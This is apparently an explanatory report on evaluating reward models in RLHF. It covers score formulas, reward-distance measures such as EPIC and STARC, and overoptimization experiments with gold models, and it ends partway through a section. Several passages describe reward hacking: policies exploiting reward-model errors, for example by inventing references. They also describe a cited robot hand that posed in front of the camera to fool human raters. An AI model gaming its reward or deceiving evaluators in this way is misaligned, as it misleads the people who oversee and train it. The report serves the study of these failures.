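# Why Reward Models Are Hard to Evaluate

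## What a reward model does and what evaluating one would mean

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model toward the answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and traditionally a programmer wrote the rule for calculating that reward. Such a rule is often easy to write for a game, because games usually have a score, but it is close to hopeless for judging writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots, and asks which is better. Readers will have opinions, but nobody could write a function that settles the question.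 People can still compare answers, and a reward model learns from a finite set of their comparisons to score any answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that in 2011 independently began to infer an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviors. Researchers applied it to games and robots before language models.

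### From comparisons to a trained policy

The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate good example answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the rest into three steps. First, developers sample answers from the model and collect human feedback on them, most often by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. Second, they fit a reward model to these judgments. Third, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In practice, teams repeat the cycle because the updated policy produces answers unlike those in the first batch of comparisons.

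The reward model is usually a language model too, often a copy of the one developers are about to train. They add a small layer that converts the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

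$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73: a 73% chance that the person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training makes these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. For a comparison in which the person chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

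$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if the person chose the second. In both cases training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the current scores rank the two answers in the wrong order.

### The free constant

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both gives 102 and 101, which again imply a 73% chance. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the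 standard RLHF training objective.

Even if we knew the true score of every answer, the distance between those scores and a reward model's scores would mean little. A model that scored every answer 100 points too high would have a large error, but its optimal policy would still be correct. Another model could be off by only half a point on average and still rank the worse answer first on many prompts where good and bad answers have similar scores. A formal distance between reward functions therefore has to ignore any constant added to every score to be useful.

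Changing the scale of the scores, by contrast, changes the implied probability. Doubling 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises it from 73% to 88%, though the order of the answers stays the same. A test that looks only at order cannot detect this change, but the change does affect training, as the next formula shows.

### What developers do with the scores

The use that gave RLHF its name is policy gradient training, a family of methods (PPO, RLOO and GRPO are the common ones) that sample answers from the current policy, score them with the reward model, and make the better-scored answers more likely. The standard objective is

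$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the copy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models often learn to output nonsense.

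The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the policy, because it multiplies all of these weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without sampling new ones during training. It replaces the reward score with a quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities. The pairs can come from human annotators, in which case DPO needs no separate reward model. But human labels cost money, so a developer may instead have a reward model score both answers and record the higher-scored one as preferred. The standard loss uses only this preference label and ignores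 the size of the gap between the two scores.

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. A reward model that always ranked the best of sixteen answers first but scrambled the order of the other fifteen would do this perfectly. It would be less useful for training with a policy gradient method, which learns from the poor answers as well as the good ones. Whether a reward model is good therefore depends partly on how it will be used.

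A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment of the answers before deciding between them. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt for this kind of judging from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge is told to compare two answers, explain its assessment briefly, and then name the winner or declare a tie, ignoring the order and length of the answers. An evaluator can check this explanation, which a reward model that returns only a number does not provide.

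### What a good score would have to match

The judgment that a reward model should approximate is called the true reward. Casper and colleagues formally define it as a function that describes one human's desires. They make this assumption for convenience and argue at length that it is unrealistic. In three well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, so no single function could satisfy all of them.

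Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. Type B actions are worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this in only 40% of cases and values them at 0 in the rest. The evaluator's average value for B is 4, higher than the 1 for A, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model could fit these comparisons perfectly and still prefer the wrong action.

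The most common measurement is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the preferred answer above every rejected one. Guessing yields 50% on pairs and 25% when the task is to pick the best of four. Accuracy takes little compute to measure and is easy to compare across models, but the habit of reporting it is fairly recent. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the paper on InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, contains no evaluation of its reward model. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Gehrmann objects that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report accuracy but not calibration, which is whether answers with a 73% predicted chance of winning actually win about 73% of the time.

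Developers ultimately want good downstream performance, which is the quality of the policy after training against the reward model. Regret measures this as a loss, the true reward given up by training on, or choosing, one reward function when a better one was available. Suppose three candidate reward models would lead to policies with true rewards of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61. Choosing the third gives a regret of 0.09, while choosing the first gives a regret of zero, even if the first has the lowest ranking accuracy of the three.

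A reward model can also look good early in a policy's training and fail later. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. This can't be observed directly when the true reward is unavailable, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for the human. The gold model supplies the preferences from which the tested reward model learns, and later it scores the policy. This report calls such a stand-in a simulated true reward. Researchers generally make it much larger than the model they test because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the size difference imitates this. Overoptimization occurs in both best-of-N sampling and policy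 gradient training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a recent example in which the policy and its reward model each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the reward model's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold model's rating of it fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence between two models and does not claim that people would have found the answers worse.

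### Judging a reward model by the policy it produces

Kaufmann and colleagues count it as an advantage that a separate reward model can be evaluated in isolation. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They write that an evaluator who has the true reward function can judge a learned one in several ways, but that developers mostly use reward modeling because they don't have that function. Developers therefore usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and evaluating the policy's outputs.

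The result of such a test depends on much more than the reward model. Policy training is noisy and takes a lot of compute (research runs on large-scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours each), and the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture, the compute budget and smaller settings may all affect the outcome. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear which of these choices matter most. For example, suppose two reward models rank every answer identically, but one gives scores twice as large as the other's. Training with the same $\beta$ would aim at a different policy for each, and an evaluator who compared the policies would judge one reward model better, even though adjusting $\beta$ for one of them would remove the difference. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that looks beyond language models, also notes that results depend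 on the optimization algorithm and on randomness in the environment.

A reward function can also be evaluated without training a policy on it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which deals with control tasks, compares how the learned and true reward functions rank a large set of recorded behaviors. It does this partly because training a policy is expensive, and partly because a trained policy shows only what the reward function ranks highest, while a comparison of rankings also covers bad behaviors. The second reason is fair if the aim is to describe faithfully what someone wants, as the paper says its aim is. It carries less weight for a developer who needs a better policy, and the comparison requires a known true reward.

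Another reason to distrust tests of a reward model in isolation is that the policy changes during training. A benchmark's answers are fixed, while training leads the policy to produce new ones, and Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on exactly those unfamiliar answers. This doesn't always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other language models, froze it, and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against it. A check of all 25,600 answers from each run found that the reward stayed well calibrated and that its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Even so, the better reward only partly translated into a better policy. The check was possible because the questions had an answer key, and when there is a key, developers can often train on correctness directly, without a reward model.

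Without an answer key, people judge the finished policy. Human approval then both trains the reward model and serves as the test, so the failures of the two will be correlated. This is probably the most troubling point that Casper and colleagues make. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from that angle the annotators could not tell whether it had grasped the object. The same annotators would have given the result a good grade. In text, the equivalent might be a confident falsehood. Another study they cite found that people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues class the evaluation of reward models as tractable, meaning that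 better methods could address it within RLHF, but they class people's inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental.

Reward models are hard to evaluate because direct tests take many resources, the reward model and policy are entangled, and reward models are sensitive to their input. Gehrmann collects findings that they may favor long answers, confident answers, and style over content, and that the order of presentation can affect the result. Researchers have studied these difficulties using mathematical analysis, simulated true rewards, and, where they had the resources, full training runs. They have also looked for proxy tasks that take few resources and predict the outcome of training, altered the input to see whether the scores remain stable, and checked the reasons that generative reward models write.

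## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The least compute-intensive way to judge a learned reward function would be to compare it directly with the true one, without training a policy. This would require a distance that is small when the two functions lead to similar behavior and large when they don't. Most of the relevant mathematics comes from control problems such as steering a robot arm, where an agent acts many times in a row. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$ and lands in a new state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each such *transition*. A policy's *return* is the expected sum of its rewards, where the reward $t$ steps after the first is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. Answering a prompt is the special case with only one step.

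### Why subtracting the scores fails

The $L_2$ distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all transitions, doesn't reliably show whether they rank policies similarly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why in a footnote. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces one that is very far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. If a reward function has tiny values, reversing its sign produces one that is very close to it, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

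Like rescaling, *potential shaping* preserves the ordering of policies. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, and the two cancel after discounting. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which no policy can influence. Engineers use such terms as hints to speed up learning. In the one-step case, shaping adds an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

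When an action has uncertain outcomes, one can also move reward between them while keeping the average fixed. An action that always gives a reward of 5 and one that gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise are worth the same to an agent that maximizes expected return. Skalse and a coauthor had proved earlier that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

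### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed what they believed to be the first method for evaluating reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step, canonicalization, removes the shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

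The capital letters stand for states and actions that the evaluator draws independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average for leaving $s'$. Any potential added to the reward also appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The last term removes any constant.

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical functions over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a *Pearson distance*, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so rescaling a reward function doesn't change the distance either.

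A world with two places, the goal and everywhere else, can illustrate this. The agent can move to either place at any time, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The first reward function, $R_1$, gives 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The second, $R_2$, gives 4 for arriving at the goal, $-4$ for leaving it, and 0 for staying there.

| Move | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $C(R_1)$ | $C(R_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
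| Arrive at the goal | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave the goal | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Stay at the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of 0.38. In $R_2$, moves from elsewhere average 2, moves from the goal average −2, and all four moves average 0, so the canonical reward for arriving at the goal is $4 + 0.5(-2) - 2 - 0 = 1$. Calculating the other entries the same way shows that the canonical version of $R_2$ is exactly twice that of $R_1$, so their correlation is 1 and their EPIC distance is zero. The distance should be zero because $R_2$ is $R_1$ doubled and then shaped with a potential of 4 at the goal.

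Gleave and colleagues also proved a regret bound. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be the optimal policies for reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The result depends heavily on $K$, which measures how thinly the coverage distribution samples the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If a policy always makes a certain transition, and that transition appears once in 1,000 draws from the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 1,000.

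Their experiments show that the distance can depend heavily on which transitions are used to compute it. In a simulated maze, they first used transitions from an agent that moved at random. A reward function learned by regression had a distance of 0.036 from the true one, and one learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069. Policies trained on them had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two reward functions learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of about −27 and −31. For these four, a smaller distance went with a higher return. But the researchers also built a deceptive reward function, Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal. Its distance was 0.017, the lowest of the five, yet the policy trained on it had a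 return of −30. On data from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the distance was only 0.00005. Of the three datasets, only a mixture of random and expert behavior revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.40.

### DARD and STARC

The independent draws in the canonicalization formula pair states with successors that could never follow them, such as a robot on the opposite side of a room one step later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learned reward function has not seen such transitions in training, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. The paper's replacement, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics. In a robot-arm task, EPIC placed a preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward than a regression-learned one (0.165 against 0.182), although training on them gave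 policies with returns of 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the regression-learned reward as closer.

DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighboring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with small time steps and a smooth reward function. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still affect the result, because one of the averages pairs a state reached from $s$ with a state reached from $s'$, and the agent may have no way to get from the first to the second.

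STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to give a bound on regret. A STARC distance canonicalizes each reward function to remove the effects of shaping and of redistributing reward among outcomes, divides each result by a measure of its size, and takes the distance between the two. One way to canonicalize is to replace each reward with the average of $R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')$ over the action's outcomes $S'$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$. Any policy works, including a random one.

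Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a policy's return under $R_1$ and $R_2$. For every STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

The STARC bound covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under $R_2$, whereas the original EPIC bound covers only optimal policies. The STARC bound also expresses the loss as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when that gap is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC satisfies no bound of the STARC form.

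They also prove a lower bound of the same form: for another constant $L$, there are always two policies for which the loss is at least $L$ times the range times the distance. A large distance therefore means that harm is possible. EPIC cannot guarantee this, and Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance could do so for all environments at once, since every reward function is harmless in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first. But the lower bound only guarantees that two such policies exist, and training may never produce either of them.

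Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances track regret, the loss from actual optimization. On 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, the correlations with regret were 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm environment, sampling noise badly inflated the estimates, but the order of the candidate rewards was still sensible. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which has a true distance of zero, and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward.

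Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing a value function can take about as much compute as training a policy, and these methods are meant to avoid that computation. Their own distance measure is more similar to EPIC, with added averaging terms that make it less sensitive to missing transitions.

All of these distances depend on the reward function that the evaluator treats as the truth, so a small distance is a good sign only if that reference reflects what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applied EPIC to reward functions that language models had written as computer code for simulated robots. The paper cites the distances as further evidence that later rounds of revision mainly tune coefficients and rarely change a function's structure. But some of the benchmarks' own reward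 functions did a poor job of capturing what people wanted. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

### Low error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out data that resemble its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows that low error on the data distribution does not guarantee low regret after optimization.

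A learned reward function can be close to the true one on a policy's own answers and still give bad results when a policy maximizes it. Suppose a policy answers a single prompt. Half the time it gives a good answer, with a true reward of 1, and almost all the rest of the time it gives a poor one, with a true reward of 0. Once in 1,000 answers it produces a list of invented references, also worth 0. The learned reward function scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the invented references a 2. Over the policy's own answers, its average error is 0.002 and its Pearson distance from the true reward is 0.06. Any test on a few hundred samples would probably pass it. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward invents references every time, so the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

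A small enough error would rule this out. If the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$ and every answer has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, then the answer that the learned function scores highest is at most $\varepsilon/p$ worse than the truly best one. In the example $p$ is 0.001, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. The guarantee is useless for real text because the probabilities are too small. An answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

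More data may not help if the same answers keep being left out. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a choice between four actions in which the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward function falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. A cautious policy, which lowers each action's score in proportion to its uncertainty, has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, with few samples, a bad option can look excellent by luck, and a maximizing policy will pick it even if another option has a long record of high rewards. Maximizing is therefore reliable only with good data on every option, whereas the cautious policy requires good data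 only on an option worth choosing.

### What a KL penalty changes

The KL penalty in RLHF should protect the policy from rare answers, and in the example it does if the penalty is strong enough. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective invents references in 0.4% of its answers, and its average true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. With $\beta = 0.1$, it invents them in 98% of its answers, and its true reward falls to 0.02. The reward function and its measured error are the same in both cases. The number of samples has a similar effect in best-of-N sampling. The chance of selecting the invented references is under 2% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000.

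The error in this example is at most 2. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper bound. The results depend on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If they are, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence close to zero and a true reward no better than at the start. Such a policy behaves normally almost always and very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. This adds little KL divergence because heavy tails make those answers less rare under the original policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound.

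Kwa and colleagues then looked at two real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring, but the favorable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that they are.

These results describe policies that exist or that an optimizer would reach in the limit, but real training stops earlier. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with one prompt, that reward errors barely affect policy gradient training over a fixed time if they occur only on sufficiently improbable answers. The maximum probability these answers can have shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The paper concludes that deviation from the true reward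 is not enough to judge a reward model, since the starting policy and the training algorithm also matter.

### Applying the distances to language models

If the state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, the discount factor $\gamma$ can be zero, and EPIC's canonicalization reduces to subtracting the average score for each prompt. The distance then depends only on the correlation between the two functions' adjusted scores, so computing it takes little more than scoring a set of answers with both functions. However, the evaluator has to draw answers separately for each prompt. EPIC as defined draws actions independently of states, so the average for a prompt would include answers to other prompts, which are unrealistic pairings.

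EPIC and STARC both discard the scale of the reward. Scale affects training under a KL penalty, so two reward functions with a distance of zero can still produce different trained policies.

The evaluator must also decide whose answers to use. Answers from the starting policy are easy to get, but they are a poor guide to where training will lead, and a repeat of Mirage would go unnoticed. Random strings of tokens can include any possible answer, but nearly all of them are gibberish. The choice affects even the shape of a reward model's score distribution. When Kwa and colleagues used Starling to score random strings, the scores were skewed to the right and the evidence on their tails was ambiguous, while the scores for Llama's texts were skewed to the left and appeared light-tailed. The maze experiments favor mixing several sources. For language models, that might mean pooling answers from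 weak, strong and already optimized policies, though the pool would still miss whatever a new policy discovers.

The true reward is the hardest missing piece to obtain. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distance measures when a dataset contains true rewards, and the experiments on EPIC, DARD and STARC all had them, in mazes, simulated robots and random toy problems. Without true rewards, one can still measure the distance between reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) does this for language models on two collections of opinion data, using general-purpose distances between probability distributions, and also compares the models with the opinions of survey respondents. It finds that the match with respondents depends largely on the reward model. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions by distance and putting more trust in large groups, because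 several methods arrived at a similar result. For language models, I expect this to be weak evidence, since reward models often share training data and base models and can therefore share mistakes.

They also suggest training one reward function on a large set of human data and using it in place of the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\varepsilon$. But nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ when the true reward is human judgment.

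## Experiments in which a second model stands in for human judgment

Researchers can simulate the true reward with a second model and measure how much of that reward a policy loses by following an imperfect imitation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They chose it because they needed many measurements and expected small differences between policies, which would have made human labels too expensive.

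Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each trained reward model, using best-of-N sampling and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

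### Curves that rise and fall

As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score typically rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score peaks one standard deviation above its starting value at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to its starting value at 16. Halving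 $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to a divergence of 16.

The researchers found the formulas by trying different forms, so a good fit to existing data would be weak evidence for them. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using results for N up to 1,000, also predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. No formula satisfactorily fit the learned reward models' own scores, which is a problem for developers because they see only those scores in real training.

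Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score falls. It makes the true reward rise more slowly than the learned score but doesn't reverse the rise, and neither do the light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from answers unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

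### How far best-of-N moves a policy

For best-of-N sampling, Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence. They calculated it with a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. If there are no ties and each answer is very improbable, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random answer. The best of N answers has a $u$ below $t$ only if all N do, which has probability $t^N$, so its density at $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

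With N = 4, the natural logarithm of N is 1.39, and subtracting 0.75 gives 0.64. With N = 32, the result is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50. The formula doesn't include the reward model, so one that scored answers arbitrarily would move the policy just as far as a perfect one.

Later work treats the formula as an upper bound. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved the claim that it is exact, using a model with two answers, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. Even a policy that always gives the good answer has a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. At N = 4 the true divergence is 0.46, but the formula gives 0.64. At N = 32 the true divergence is 0.69, but the formula gives 2.50. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability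 of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 32 is at most 0.002. The formula is therefore safe for long free-form answers but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to improve the policy and to reach overoptimization. When they plotted gold scores against the learned reward model's scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

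### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models produced higher gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit all reward model sizes, so the benefit of size appeared entirely in $\beta$. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

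Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but showing a reward model the same data four times did not change it.

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as that of size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up this question. They assume that the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain in gold score is at most

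$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that comparisons carry information only about the answers in them. There are at most $2M$ of these, and the number of random draws limits how good the best one is likely to be. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

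Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score did grow about as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data could not distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse. For the two larger models, with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than every alternative. The slow growth persisted when the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels.

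The experiment's design limits what developers can conclude from it. Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons for every prompt, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. It is therefore unclear whether the gains came from more comparisons or from more varied prompts. The researchers also used the gold score to choose the best N for each reward model, which a developer cannot do. Finally, they selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy rather than training one.

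### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Developers would like to know whether a quick test on held-out comparisons can predict these outcomes. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) examined the question more directly, using ranking accuracy.

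They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of a gold model and an imitation. The design needs only ten optimized policies per method to cover all 90 pairs, but because the pairs share these policies, they are not independent evidence.

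Wen and colleagues compared a policy $\pi$ optimized for the imitation with a policy $\pi^*$ optimized for the gold model under the same settings. With $J$ for the average gold score and $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, they computed

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

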